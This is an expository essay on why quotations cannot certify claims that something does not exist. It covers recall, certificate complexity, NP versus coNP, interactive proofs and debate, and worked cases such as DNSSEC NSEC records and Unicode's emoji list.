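# Claims that nothing exists: why no quotation can certify an absence, and what can be offered instead

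## What it means to claim that nothing exists, and what a quotation can show

A negative existential claim is a statement that nothing in some domain has a given property. Examples are "no trial has tested this drug for this condition", "nobody has done this experiment before", "the codebase has no function that validates dates" and "no counterexample to this conjecture exists". People use such claims to justify a new trial, a grant application, new code or more work on a proof, and they increasingly get these claims from AI systems. A single example refutes such a claim, but establishing that the claim is true is much harder. Quoting a source, the usual way to support an AI system's answer, mostly does not work for these claims.

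### The parts of the claim

The four claims share a logical form. With D for the domain and P for the property, it is:

¬∃x ∈ D: P(x), which is equivalent to ∀x ∈ D: ¬P(x)

In words, no x in D has P, or equivalently, every x in D lacks P. The second wording is more useful to keep in mind, because someone who says that no trial has tested the drug is making a claim about every trial, including those they have never heard of.

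The domain is the set of things the claim is about. A witness is a single item that settles the question once somebody produces it.

| Claim | Domain | Property | Witness against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study | All published trials | Tests this drug for this condition | One such trial |
| No precedent | All experiments anyone has reported | Matches the planned experiment | One earlier report |
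| No function | All functions in one repository | Validates dates | One such function |
| No counterexample | All whole numbers, say | Breaks the conjecture | One such number |

These domains differ in how completely they can be searched and how clearly they are defined. A programmer can read a repository to the end. The whole numbers never end, but nobody disputes what counts as one. Published trials are finite in number, yet no one has a full list, and the word "published" excludes a trial that its sponsor stopped early and never wrote up. The property can be unclear too, as when two researchers may disagree about whether an earlier experiment was "the same" one.

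The remaining term is recall, the share of existing relevant items that a search finds. For example, if 20 relevant trials exist and a search returns 17, its recall is 85%. If a claim of absence is true, recall is undefined because the denominator is zero. Such a claim should instead be judged by the chance that the search would have found a single item if one existed. A search with a 60% chance of finding a lone trial has a 40% chance of missing it, and the empty result would look the same as if no trial existed.

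Some AI products are designed to answer this kind of question. *FutureHouse Platform* (Skarlinski, Nadolski and colleagues, 2025) announced four AI agents for scientists, including Owl, formerly called HasAnyone, which answers "Has anyone done X before?" Edison Scientific, the commercial spinout of FutureHouse, now offers the agent as Precedent. In the documentation's example, a researcher about to alter a gene called SSR1 in pseudoislets, which are clusters of pancreatic cells reassembled in the laboratory, asks whether anyone has attempted a "similar" approach with this variant. The answer depends heavily on how the agent interprets "similar".

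A "yes" gives the researcher a paper to open, but a "no" does not, so the reliability of a "no" depends on the search. The launch announcement compares FutureHouse's agents with other models on precision (correct answers as a share of questions answered) and accuracy (correct answers as a share of all questions). Neither figure measures how likely Owl is to find a precedent that exists.

### How a quotation supports an answer

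Attaching the evidence is a well-developed way to make ordinary factual answers checkable. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on the subject, of which only 13% worked with quotations; most cited a document or a paragraph. A quotation saves the reader from searching the source for the relevant words.

DeepMind's GopherCite is an early example whose workings are public. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system passed each question to Google Search and gave the resulting pages to a language model with 280 billion parameters. The model wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page, in a fixed format. For the quotation, the software allowed only words that continued an exact passage of the page, so the model could not invent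 one. Without this constraint, the trained model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. The system generated up to 64 candidate answers per question, and a second model, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, picked the best.

Human raters then judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The quotation counted as support only if it convinced the rater, without further information, that the whole answer was true. The best versions of GopherCite met both criteria for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions asking for an explanation.

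A quotation needs two separate checks. The first is an existence check, to find out whether the passage appears in the source, and a program can do it by matching text. The second is a support check, to decide whether the passage makes the answer true, which takes judgement.

Current systems can mostly check that a quotation exists in its source. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits the user's documents into sentences and has the model output pointers to them, which software replaces with the cited text. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid. In *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking financial agents, a program discards any quotation that is not in the evidence or does not contain the number it is meant to support. The number in a quotation that passes may still be for the wrong year or in the wrong unit.

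Models often attach genuine quotations that don't fully support their claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked fourteen models 222 clinical questions about four practice guidelines and required a verbatim quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. In *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), four language models answered questions from firms' public records, and the answers whose quotations were all verbatim were right only 49% to 73% of the time. Automating the check for support makes it easier to check many claims, but it also adds errors. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had a model extract supporting passages for sentences in AI-written research reports, confirmed by program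 that the passages were verbatim, and then had the model judge whether they supported the sentence. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

### Why absence leaves nothing to quote

Most of the shortfall that Zhang and colleagues measured can be repaired by quoting passages the model had read but not picked. When they searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had already read, they found enough further text to raise the share of its claims that were fully supported from 37.1% to 85.1%. A claim of absence usually can't be repaired this way, because there is no better passage to quote.

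Menick and colleagues pointed this out in 2022 with the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which they noted would naively require a list of the occupations of all US presidents. Forty-five people have held the office, so a checker needs 45 quotations about careers, and one more to show that nobody else has held it. Even then, a biography that gives a man's occupations as lawyer and senator does not rule out two years in a computing laboratory. Each passage covers only part of the domain.

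Forty-five is a small domain compared with PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, which has 38 million papers according to FutureHouse. Quoting one sentence from each paper would not show that no study has tested the drug, because a sentence that wasn't quoted might report the test. Whether a cleverer kind of short proof could show this is a question for complexity theory, and in general the answer seems to be no.

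Fact-checking systems face the same difficulty when they have to decide whether a passage refutes a claim that something exists. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, gave a model the claim that there is a music genre called benzodiazepine, together with a passage defining benzodiazepines as a class of drugs. The benchmark's annotators had labelled the claim as refuted. The model did not, and it was logically right, because a word can name both a drug and a genre. Common sense supports the annotators, but it draws on a great deal of knowledge that is not in the passage. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has language models write encyclopedia articles, made the stricter reading a rule for its automatic fact-checker. If the evidence does not mention the thing, the verdict is "insufficient" and never "refuted". *LLMpedia* found that a checker without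 this rule treats a missing mention as a contradiction and counts too many claims as false.

People make the same mistake in heated arguments. In one transcript from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), two debaters argue about a short story before a judge who can see only the passages they quote. One debater quotes a character's words, with their exact positions in the text, to show that the character is honest, then asserts that the story contains no textual evidence that she lied. The judge can check the quotation but has only the debater's word for the second claim, which matters more.

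A requirement to quote can also push a system towards the wrong answer. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it replied "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. If no page says that Red Bull does not make wings grow, the system has nothing to quote in support of a true answer. Across the benchmark, raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Satire and fiction account for some of that gap, so it is not due only to a lack of pages that deny false claims.

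Current tests tend to leave out answers that report finding nothing. Zhang and colleagues told their models to say so if the guidelines held nothing relevant, then removed any such sentence before scoring, reasoning that reporting the absence of an answer "is not a claim". That rule is sensible for a test of quotations. But every question came from some section of the guidelines, so a model that reported no guidance would almost always have been wrong, and the scoring would have missed the mistake. Because the retrieval step missed the section behind a question about 8% of the time, a model could read everything it received, find nothing, and still be wrong about the guidelines as a whole.

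Menick and colleagues suggested testing negative claims by debate, where a claim is accepted if an opponent tries hard to produce evidence against it and fails. This is an improvement because it gives someone a reason to look for that evidence. But the result still depends on recall, which here is how likely the opponent was to find such evidence if it existed.

### What a quotation can still do

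A quotation can still help with a claim of absence by reporting that someone else made the claim, stating a fact that rules the thing out, or stating that a list is complete.

**Reporting someone else's claim.** Schreieder and colleagues write that "no approach cites entire knowledge graphs", a knowledge graph being a database of facts stored as links between entities. An AI system asked whether any language model cites whole knowledge graphs could quote that sentence, and the quotation would pass an existence check and look like perfect support. But it shows only that three researchers, who searched in February 2025 and kept 134 papers out of 805, found no such approach among them. Their review does not cover anything published after that search. The system should therefore give the claim's source, date and scope along with the quotation: "Schreieder and colleagues found none in the 134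 papers they reviewed, from a search in February 2025."

Testimony can be very good evidence of an absence. One claim in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues was that Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case had been declared as of March 11, 2020, and it was refuted with a passage reporting no confirmed cases on that date. Such a report is close to conclusive if it comes from the health department that keeps the count. The reader is still relying on the department's records, though, and the quotation proves only that the department reported no confirmed cases.

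**Stating a fact that rules the thing out.** With this method, the quoted passage can be entirely positive. For example, thirty of the 45 US presidents had died by the end of 1945, and their dates of death are easy to quote. If nobody did AI research before 1946, we can rule out those thirty without reading their biographies. But that premise is another negative existential claim, and it covers everyone who lived before 1946. It is also open to dispute, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their paper on networks of artificial neurons in 1943. The method replaces a question about thirty politicians' careers with one about when AI research began. The new question is easier to argue about, but someone still has to argue it, and the other fifteen presidents have to be ruled out some other way.

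**Stating that a list is complete.** The FutureHouse announcement states that the platform "is launching with four agents" and describes each. Three work with the scientific literature and one plans chemistry experiments. A reader can conclude that on May 1, 2025 the platform had no agent dedicated to analysing a laboratory's own data. This conclusion depends mainly on the word "four", because without a stated total there could be a fifth agent that the announcement didn't describe. The reader still has to check each description, which is quick, and trust FutureHouse's count, which is reasonable for its own products.

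The conclusion holds only for that platform at that date. Edison Scientific now lists five agents, and one of them, Analysis, processes experimental data from laboratories. Someone who accurately quoted the 2025 sentence today to show that no such agent exists would be wrong. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a test of how language models handle missing facts, states in its instructions that a list complete for another period or another collection does not count as complete for the question.

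## Why one example proves existence but absence has no short proof in general

A complete list lets a reader rule something out because it accounts for every item in the domain. Without one, the reader has to check the items directly. A puzzle about closed boxes shows how many must be checked.

### The closed boxes

There are n closed boxes, and any of them may hold a prize. Opening one box that holds a prize proves that a prize exists, but proving that there is none requires opening all n.

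The proof uses an imaginary adversary who decides what each box contains only when the searcher opens it, and who may choose anything consistent with the boxes already open. Say there are 1,000 boxes, and every box the searcher opens is empty. If the searcher announces that there is no prize before opening all of them, some box, say box 7, is still closed. What the searcher has seen is consistent with 1,000 empty boxes and also with a prize in box 7. The searcher would have opened the same boxes and given the same answer in either case, because each choice depended only on what earlier boxes had contained. The adversary can therefore put a prize in box 7 and make the answer wrong. A method that is never wrong has to open all 1,000 boxes before announcing that there is no prize.

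Even someone who already knows that there is no prize can't prove it without opening every box. Suppose an insider lists some boxes and says that opening them will prove there is no prize. If the list leaves out box 7, the listed boxes would look the same whether or not box 7 held a prize, so a checker who accepts the list could be wrong.

Complexity theorists state this result using the OR function, which takes n entries, each 0 or 1, and equals 1 if at least one entry is 1. The certificate complexity of a function at a given input is the smallest number of entries you must reveal to settle the function's value. For OR, it is 1 when at least one entry is 1 and n when every entry is 0. If each entry represents a paper, a quotation covers at most one of the n papers, and often only part of it.

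Accepting some risk of error shortens the search only a little. Someone who opens 900 of the 1,000 boxes at random will miss a lone prize 10% of the time. How much such a search should change anyone's belief is a separate calculation.

A better way to save work is to test many boxes at once. If a scale could show whether any of 500 boxes held something, two weighings would be enough to check 1,000 boxes. A search engine works similarly, since a single query can return zero results from the 38 million papers in PubMed. But somebody had to go through those papers to build the index, and they may have recorded only the titles and abstracts. The person who runs the query does little work because they are trusting the index.

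### Two people with separate lists

The information needed to check a claim is often split between two people. Suppose Alice has a list of every paper that tests a drug, and Bob has a list of every paper about a condition. They use the same numbering for all n papers and want to know whether any paper is on both lists. Computer scientists call this problem set disjointness, and they measure its difficulty by the number of bits (zeros and ones) the two must exchange.

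Suppose two people each have a list of papers drawn from the same collection of 38 million. If a paper is on both lists, a helper can prove it by giving the paper's number, which each person then looks up on their own list. That number takes 26 bits. If no paper is on both lists, proving it can take 38 million bits, one for each paper in the collection.

The argument for this bound resembles the one about the boxes. There are 2ⁿ cases in which Bob's list contains exactly the papers missing from Alice's, one for each list Alice could have, and in all of them the lists don't overlap. If the same message convinced both people in two of these cases, Alice would accept it with either list A or list B, and Bob would accept it with either everything outside A or everything outside B. Since A and B differ, some paper is in only one of them, say A. If Alice has A and Bob has everything outside B,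 that paper is on both lists, yet both people still accept the message as proof that the lists don't overlap. So each of the 2ⁿ cases needs its own message, and 2ⁿ different messages can't all be shorter than n bits.

Alice can always reach this bound by sending her whole list as a string of n yes-or-no marks, which for PubMed comes to 4.75 megabytes. In papers published in 1992, Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger, and separately Alexander Razborov, proved that the number of bits the two of them must exchange still grows in proportion to n even if they can talk back and forth, toss coins and accept a small chance of error.

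These bounds are for the worst case. If only 200 papers test the drug, Alice can send their numbers in 5,200 bits and Bob can check each one. That is a short proof of absence, but it depends on Alice's list being complete.

### Satisfiability, NP and coNP

Nobody can work out what is in a closed box by thinking about it. In other problems a short description fixes everything, and the difficulty lies in working out what follows from it. The standard example is satisfiability. A Boolean formula joins variables, each either true or false, with "and", "or" and "not". It is satisfiable if some choice of values, called an assignment, makes the whole formula true. For example:

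(x or y) and (not y)

This formula is satisfiable, and the assignment "x true, y false" is a witness. Adding one more condition makes it unsatisfiable:

(x or y) and (not x) and (not y)

Two variables have four possible assignments, but 100 variables have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Anyone who has a satisfying assignment can write it down as 100 letters, and a computer can confirm it almost instantly. Showing that none exists by trying them all would take about 40 trillion years at a billion assignments a second.

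Complexity theorists call a certificate short if its length is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. Checking it must take polynomial time too. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. A satisfying assignment is a short certificate that a formula is satisfiable, so "Is this formula satisfiable?" is in NP and "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP. If NP and coNP were the same class, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate of unsatisfiability.

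The usual conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, implies that no method of proof has a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula. Many particular formulas can still have one. In the formula above, the last two conditions make both variables false, which contradicts the first condition. A formula is unsatisfiable when its negation is a tautology, meaning a formula that every assignment makes true. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) states that some proof system has a polynomially long proof of every tautology if and only if NP = coNP.

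Researchers have proved that certain weak proof systems fail this test. Their usual example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes without two sharing. A person can prove this in a line by counting. Krajíček's *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems* (2026) recounts how he and others showed that the proofs become exponentially long in systems limited to formulas of a fixed nesting depth. Systems that can count have short proofs of the principle. For systems that can track only remainders, such as whether a number is odd or even, nobody has proved that long proofs are necessary, and the problem has been open for more than thirty years. The same question is open for ordinary textbook logic, according to Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a status list that one person maintains.

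### Whether the conjecture is still open

AI systems settled so many problems in this field in the autumn of 2026 that the status of NP ≠ coNP needs checking. "Nobody has proved it" is itself a claim of absence, and part of it follows from the better-known claim that nobody has proved P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could answer both "yes" and "no", and NP would equal coNP. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity dated December 3, 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics, so as of that date he knew of no accepted proof that NP ≠ coNP.

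This reasoning doesn't exclude a proof that NP = coNP, which would leave P versus NP open. The evidence against such a proof is more indirect. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (October 2026) derives a statement stronger than NP ≠ coNP from an unproved hypothesis about how much information two strings share. Publishing that would be odd if its authors knew of a proof that NP = coNP. Such a proof would also be among the largest results in the field, and Fortnow writes about those within days.

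All this applies only to public results. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies are holding back some of their models' results.

Experts disagree about how long P versus NP will stay open. On November 23, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI published its own proof at almost the same time. Two days later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". P ≠ NP is a claim of absence too, and he points out that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether absence has short proofs, because NP could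 still equal coNP.

One of the AI results does bear on the length of such proofs. Researchers had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which solving formulas with three variables per condition takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October an OpenAI model refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, for formulas with n variables and m conditions of any fixed size, as

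(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The O( ) notation hides constant factors. The algorithm counts the satisfying assignments, so a full record of a run that ends at zero proves there are none. For any fixed c, every unsatisfiable formula of this type therefore has a proof shorter than 2ᶜⁿ once n is large enough, although the bound is still far above any polynomial.

The improvement has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, more than any computer could store.

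### When the checker can ask questions

A certificate is a one-way message, and a checker who can also ask unpredictable questions can verify much more. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker who has limited time, doesn't trust the prover and can toss coins. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that an interactive proof can establish that a formula is unsatisfiable. Adi Shamir then extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is the equation IP = PSPACE, which Fortnow uses in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Since PSPACE contains coNP, every problem in coNP has an interactive proof of absence.

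The method, called the sum-check protocol, turns the formula into ordinary arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "and" becomes multiplication. The unsatisfiable formula above turns into:

g(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y)

At each of the four assignments, g is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. The sum of the four values is the number of satisfying assignments, so the prover has to show that it is 0. The checker could add four numbers directly, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ of them. The prover and the checker work with remainders after division by a prime, here 101. The prime must be larger than the number of assignments, so that a count above zero can't leave a remainder of 0.

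1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaves x as an unknown, and sends the result, p(x) = x − x². The checker confirms that p(0) + p(1) = 0, as the prover claims.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5, and calculates p(5) = −20. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = −20.
3. The prover sends g with x = 5 and y as the unknown, q(y) = −20 + 36y − 16y². The checker confirms that q(0) + q(1) = −20.
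4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 7, and calculates q(7) = −552. It then puts x = 5 and y = 7 into the original formula for g, gets −552 as well, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover lies. Without the condition "not x", the formula has one satisfying assignment, and the true first message would be p(x) = x. This fails the first check because p(0) + p(1) is 1, not 0. So the prover has to send something else, such as 1 − 2x, which passes. But two different lines meet at most once, and modulo 101 these two meet only at x = 34. If the checker picks any other number, the prover has committed to a false value and has to lie again about y. The polynomials in that round have degree at most 2, so a false one can agree with the true one at no more than two points. The prover therefore gets away with the lie with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%.

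The protocol scales well for the checker. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 conditions of three variables each, the prover sends 100 polynomials with at most 401 coefficients each, or about 40,000 numbers. With a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, the checker accepts a false claim less than once in 10²⁵ attempts. The prover may still need an enormous amount of computing to produce the polynomials.

Random questions work here because a low-degree polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is non-zero at almost every point of a large enough range, so checking one random point is usually enough to show this. By contrast, a random check would almost certainly miss a prize hidden in one box out of a billion. Fortnow draws the same contrast in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) when he explains why that result leaves P versus NP open. Random sampling can efficiently detect whether an algebraic circuit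 computes a non-zero polynomial, whereas finding out whether a Boolean formula is ever true is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP.

A saved transcript is much weaker evidence than the conversation itself. A prover who knew in advance that the checker would pick 34 could have lied successfully, so a later reader has to trust that the questions were unpredictable. Cryptographers can replace the checker's coin tosses with a hash function, a fixed scrambling procedure, to produce a short file that anyone can check. However, files that pass the check for a false claim can exist, and the method relies on the assumption that nobody can find one in practice.

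For most claims of absence, the larger obstacle is that the method needs a formal statement. The checker calculates g from the formula in the last step, so it must have the whole formula. For "no trial has tested this drug", g would have to encode every trial and an exact rule for what counts as testing. A related method works for Alice and Bob's lists. Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that a prover can convince them, with on the order of √n log n bits, that their lists don't overlap. For 38 million papers this is roughly 155,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, compared with 38 million without the prover. Alice and Bob still have to read their own lists in full, and both lists must be complete.

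### When an opponent can reply

Debate needs less formality because it replaces the checker's random questions with a rival who tries to refute the claim. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's analogy with complexity classes, a polynomial-time judge can settle problems in NP after hearing a single argument, and everything in PSPACE after hearing a debate in which both sides play perfectly.

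A debate over a claim of absence needs only one exchange. Suppose one system's claim is that no published trial has tested the drug for the condition. The other system tries to name one, and the judge opens that paper. If it reports such a trial, the judge has found the claim false by reading one paper instead of 38 million. In the short-story debate described earlier, where one side claimed that the text held no evidence that a character was lying, the other side could have won the point by quoting a lie.

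The theory assumes that the opponent plays perfectly and always finds a witness if one exists, so its silence proves absence. A real opponent can miss a witness, so its silence is only a failed search, and the strength of that evidence depends on the search's recall. If both systems are copies of one model using the same index, the opponent will tend to miss whatever the first system missed, and its silence adds little evidence.

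Patent law has long used a similar procedure. An applicant claims that nobody has made an invention public before. After the European Patent Office grants a patent, anyone has nine months to oppose it, for instance by producing an earlier publication. Competitors have money at stake and often know the field better than the examiner. But if nobody opposes the patent, there may be no earlier publication, or competitors may have thought the patent wasn't worth the cost of a search.

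An opponent is also useful when the property is vague. If the first system claims that nobody has tried a "similar" experiment, the opponent might name one that used the same gene in a different type of cell. The judge then has to decide whether that counts, and the first system has to say what it meant by "similar". However, an opponent can exploit this by naming dozens of borderline examples, which all take the judge time to read.

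### Which model fits a real literature

The published literature is much more like the boxes than the formula. A formula fixes the answer for all of its 10³⁰ assignments, so a single argument might rule them all out, but no short description fixes what 38 million papers contain. Even if someone proved that NP = coNP, an unopened paper could still report the trial. The bound for the boxes is a theorem that depends on no conjecture, so proving an absence in the literature is hard however that open problem is resolved.

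Searching a literature is in some ways harder than searching the boxes. The searcher in the puzzle knows that there are 1,000 boxes and can tell when the last one is open. Nobody has a count of all trials, so a searcher who has checked every known trial can't rule out another. An open box also shows whether it holds a prize, whereas the property in a real claim can be vague. And PubMed grows by more than a million papers a year, so a search that was complete in January can be out of date by March.

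A literature is easier to search than the boxes in another way. The adversary may hide the prize in any box, but trials of diabetes drugs are unlikely to appear in journals of medieval history. A searcher who knows where such trials appear can skip most journals and still be right nearly every time. This doesn't contradict the adversary argument, which applies only to methods that must never be wrong. But the searcher's claim now depends on an extra premise about where trials are published, and a reader checking the claim must also check that premise.

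Of the other examples from the start, a code repository is easier to check than the literature, and a conjecture about the whole numbers is harder. A program can search all of a repository in seconds, provided that somebody can say exactly what counts as validating a date. The conjecture covers infinitely many cases, so checking them one by one will never confirm it, and only an argument about all of them at once can. The Riemann hypothesis, which Basu and Sabin describe as having resisted mathematicians since 1859, is a claim of this kind. It says that a certain function has no zeros away from one particular line, apart from a known set of exceptions. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding a counterexample, but the proof that an Anthropic mathematician produced with Claude's help in November 2026 settled the question.

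## First check: can this absence be proved outright?

When a claim of absence has been proved, as Fermat's Last Theorem has, nobody has to estimate how thorough the search was, so it makes sense to look for a proof first. A proof is often available when somebody controls the list of things the claim is about, or when exact rules govern what is possible. Claims about what people have published rarely meet either condition.

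### Neighbours in a sorted list

Suppose a guest list in alphabetical order goes straight from Marsh to Mendez. Those two lines prove that nobody called Martin is on it, however long the list is, because each entry in a sorted list limits what can come after it. The puzzle of the closed boxes was harder because you couldn't learn anything about the other boxes by opening one.

The proof requires a complete list in the right order, and the two entries must be next to each other. Quoting the Marsh and Mendez lines separately doesn't show that they are adjacent, because the Martin line could be between them. The quotation has to include both lines together or come with a trusted statement that one directly follows the other.

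The internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers, uses statements of this kind. Without them, an attacker could forge a reply that a name doesn't exist and cut users off from a real site. The owner of a group of names, called a zone, can sign every real entry in advance but can't sign a separate "no" for every name that somebody might mistype. RFC Editor's *Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS* explains the solution, which is to sign the gaps between the names that do exist. Each gap has an NSEC ("next secure") record. RFC 4034, the standard that defines these records, gives an example that looks like this when slightly shortened:

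```
alfa.example.com.  NSEC  host.example.com.  (A MX RRSIG NSEC)
```

The record means that alfa.example.com exists, that the next name in the zone is host.example.com, and that alfa has the types of data listed in brackets. Suppose a user asks for beta.example.com.

1. The server sends this record with the zone owner's digital signature.
2. The user's resolver, the program that looks up names, checks the signature against the owner's public key.
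3. The resolver confirms that "beta" comes after "alfa" and before "host", so the zone has no entry for beta.
4. The zone might still have a wildcard entry, *.example.com, which answers for names that have no entry of their own. To rule this out, the server sends a second record for the gap between example.com and alfa.example.com, where the wildcard would be, since an asterisk sorts before any letter.

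The types in brackets are also a complete list. AAAA, the type for newer internet addresses, isn't among them, so the same record proves that alfa has no such address.

Schlyter, who edited an earlier specification of the record, describes the NSEC records as a chain through the zone. Anyone can follow the chain and collect every name, but some owners would rather keep the names private. *DNS Security (DNSSEC) Hashed Authenticated Denial of Existence* (Blacka, 2008) describes an alternative called NSEC3, which sorts scrambled versions of the names. The resolver scrambles the name it is looking up and checks that the result falls in a gap. NSEC3 also lets an owner leave unsigned subdomains out of the chain and mark the affected gaps as "opt-out". An opt-out gap proves less because it may contain an unsigned name. The .com zone uses opt-out, so a signed gap there doesn't prove that a name is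 unregistered.

A signature shows only who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. That is enough for these proofs because the zone's owner decides which names exist. PubMed's staff don't decide which trials exist, so a signed and sorted list of every trial in PubMed would prove only that a trial isn't in PubMed. Even the zone owner's statement can go out of date. Until an old record's signature expires, an attacker can reuse it to claim that a name doesn't exist when the owner has since added it.

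### A list short enough to read

Many people remember a seahorse emoji, and in 2025 some AI chatbots also answered that one existed. According to Futurism's *In Its Confusion*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered yes and then produced a unicorn, while ChatGPT tried dozens of other emoji. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character on phones and computers, has a finite list of emoji, so anyone can settle the question by reading it. Emojipedia's *What's New On World Emoji Day 2026* (2026) expected version 18.0 to bring the total to 3,972, which would take about 66 minutes to read at one emoji a second.

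Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* reported in July 2026 that a seahorse had never been on Unicode's list. Unicode 18.0 came out on September 16 with nine new emoji characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's blog. Daniel (2025), in *ESR Report for UTC #185 (2025Q4)*, lists the nine the emoji committee had recommended: a squinting face, two thumb signs, a pickle, a monarch butterfly, a meteor, an eraser, a lighthouse and a net. So as of version 18.0, Unicode has no seahorse emoji.

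A reader can check this directly in Unicode's *emoji-data.txt* (2020), which states near the top that "All omitted code points have Emoji=No". A code point is a character's number, so the file certifies that any character it leaves out is not an emoji. But a text search of the file can miss emoji, because the file groups neighbouring characters and names only the first and last of each group. The line for "crab..unicorn" also covers the lion, the scorpion and the turkey, so a search for "scorpion" finds nothing. The file also omits emoji made by joining several characters, such as the phoenix, which is a bird joined to a fire. Another Unicode file, emoji-test.txt, is better for searching because it gives every emoji its own line, including the joined ones.

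Under Unicode's stability policy, the consortium never removes a character once it has a number, so the latest list also covers the characters in earlier versions. Someone who remembers a seahorse therefore can't be remembering a single character that Unicode later removed.

Unicode's list doesn't cover devices that predate Unicode. Emojipedia reports that the researcher Matt Sephton found a seahorse in the manual for a 1988 Toshiba word processor, among built-in pictures that the manual calls "emoji", where it takes the dragon's place in the zodiac. So it is false that there has never been a seahorse emoji, even though Unicode still has none. Nobody could have proved the broader claim by reading Unicode's list.

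### Structural obstacles

Sometimes there are too many possibilities to list, but a small part of the problem rules them all out. Suppose a conference has 200 talks to divide between a morning and an afternoon session. Talks in the same session run at the same time, so two talks that share a speaker can't be in the same session. There are about 10⁶⁰ ways to divide the talks. The organiser says that none works and points to five talks in which A conflicts with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A.

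If A is in the morning, B has to be in the afternoon, C in the morning, D in the afternoon and E in the morning. But E conflicts with A, which is also in the morning. Starting with A in the afternoon leads to the same clash. So the organiser is right, and the checker doesn't need to look at the other 195 talks.

In graph theory, the talks are points and the conflicts are lines between them. A two-colouring divides the talks into two sessions so that no conflicting talks share one. This is possible exactly when the graph has no odd cycle. The five talks form an odd cycle, and every impossible two-session timetable has a proof like the organiser's. A program can find it in about the time it takes to read the list of conflicts. The problem is much harder with three sessions. Four talks that all conflict with one another would rule out a timetable, but some impossible cases contain no such group.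 Three-colouring is NP-complete, so if every impossible case had a short proof, NP would equal coNP.

Matching problems have a similar obstacle. Suppose a hospital must assign 40 night shifts to 40 nurses, one each. There are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible rosters. If only Ahmed and Brook are qualified for three of the shifts, no roster can fill all 40, since those three shifts need three different people. In 1935 Philip Hall proved that a full matching exists exactly when every set of k shifts has at least k eligible nurses between them. So whenever the shifts can't all be filled, some set of them has too few eligible nurses, and identifying that set proves that no full roster exists.

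The hospital's proof needs more evidence than the conference's. The five conference conflicts are positive facts, so five quotations from the programme can establish them. The hospital's proof relies on the claim that only Ahmed and Brook are qualified, which is itself a claim of absence about the other 38 nurses. The checker has to read the full list of qualified nurses for each of the three shifts and trust that the lists are complete, though this is still much easier than checking 10⁴⁷ rosters.

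### Proofs too long for a person to read

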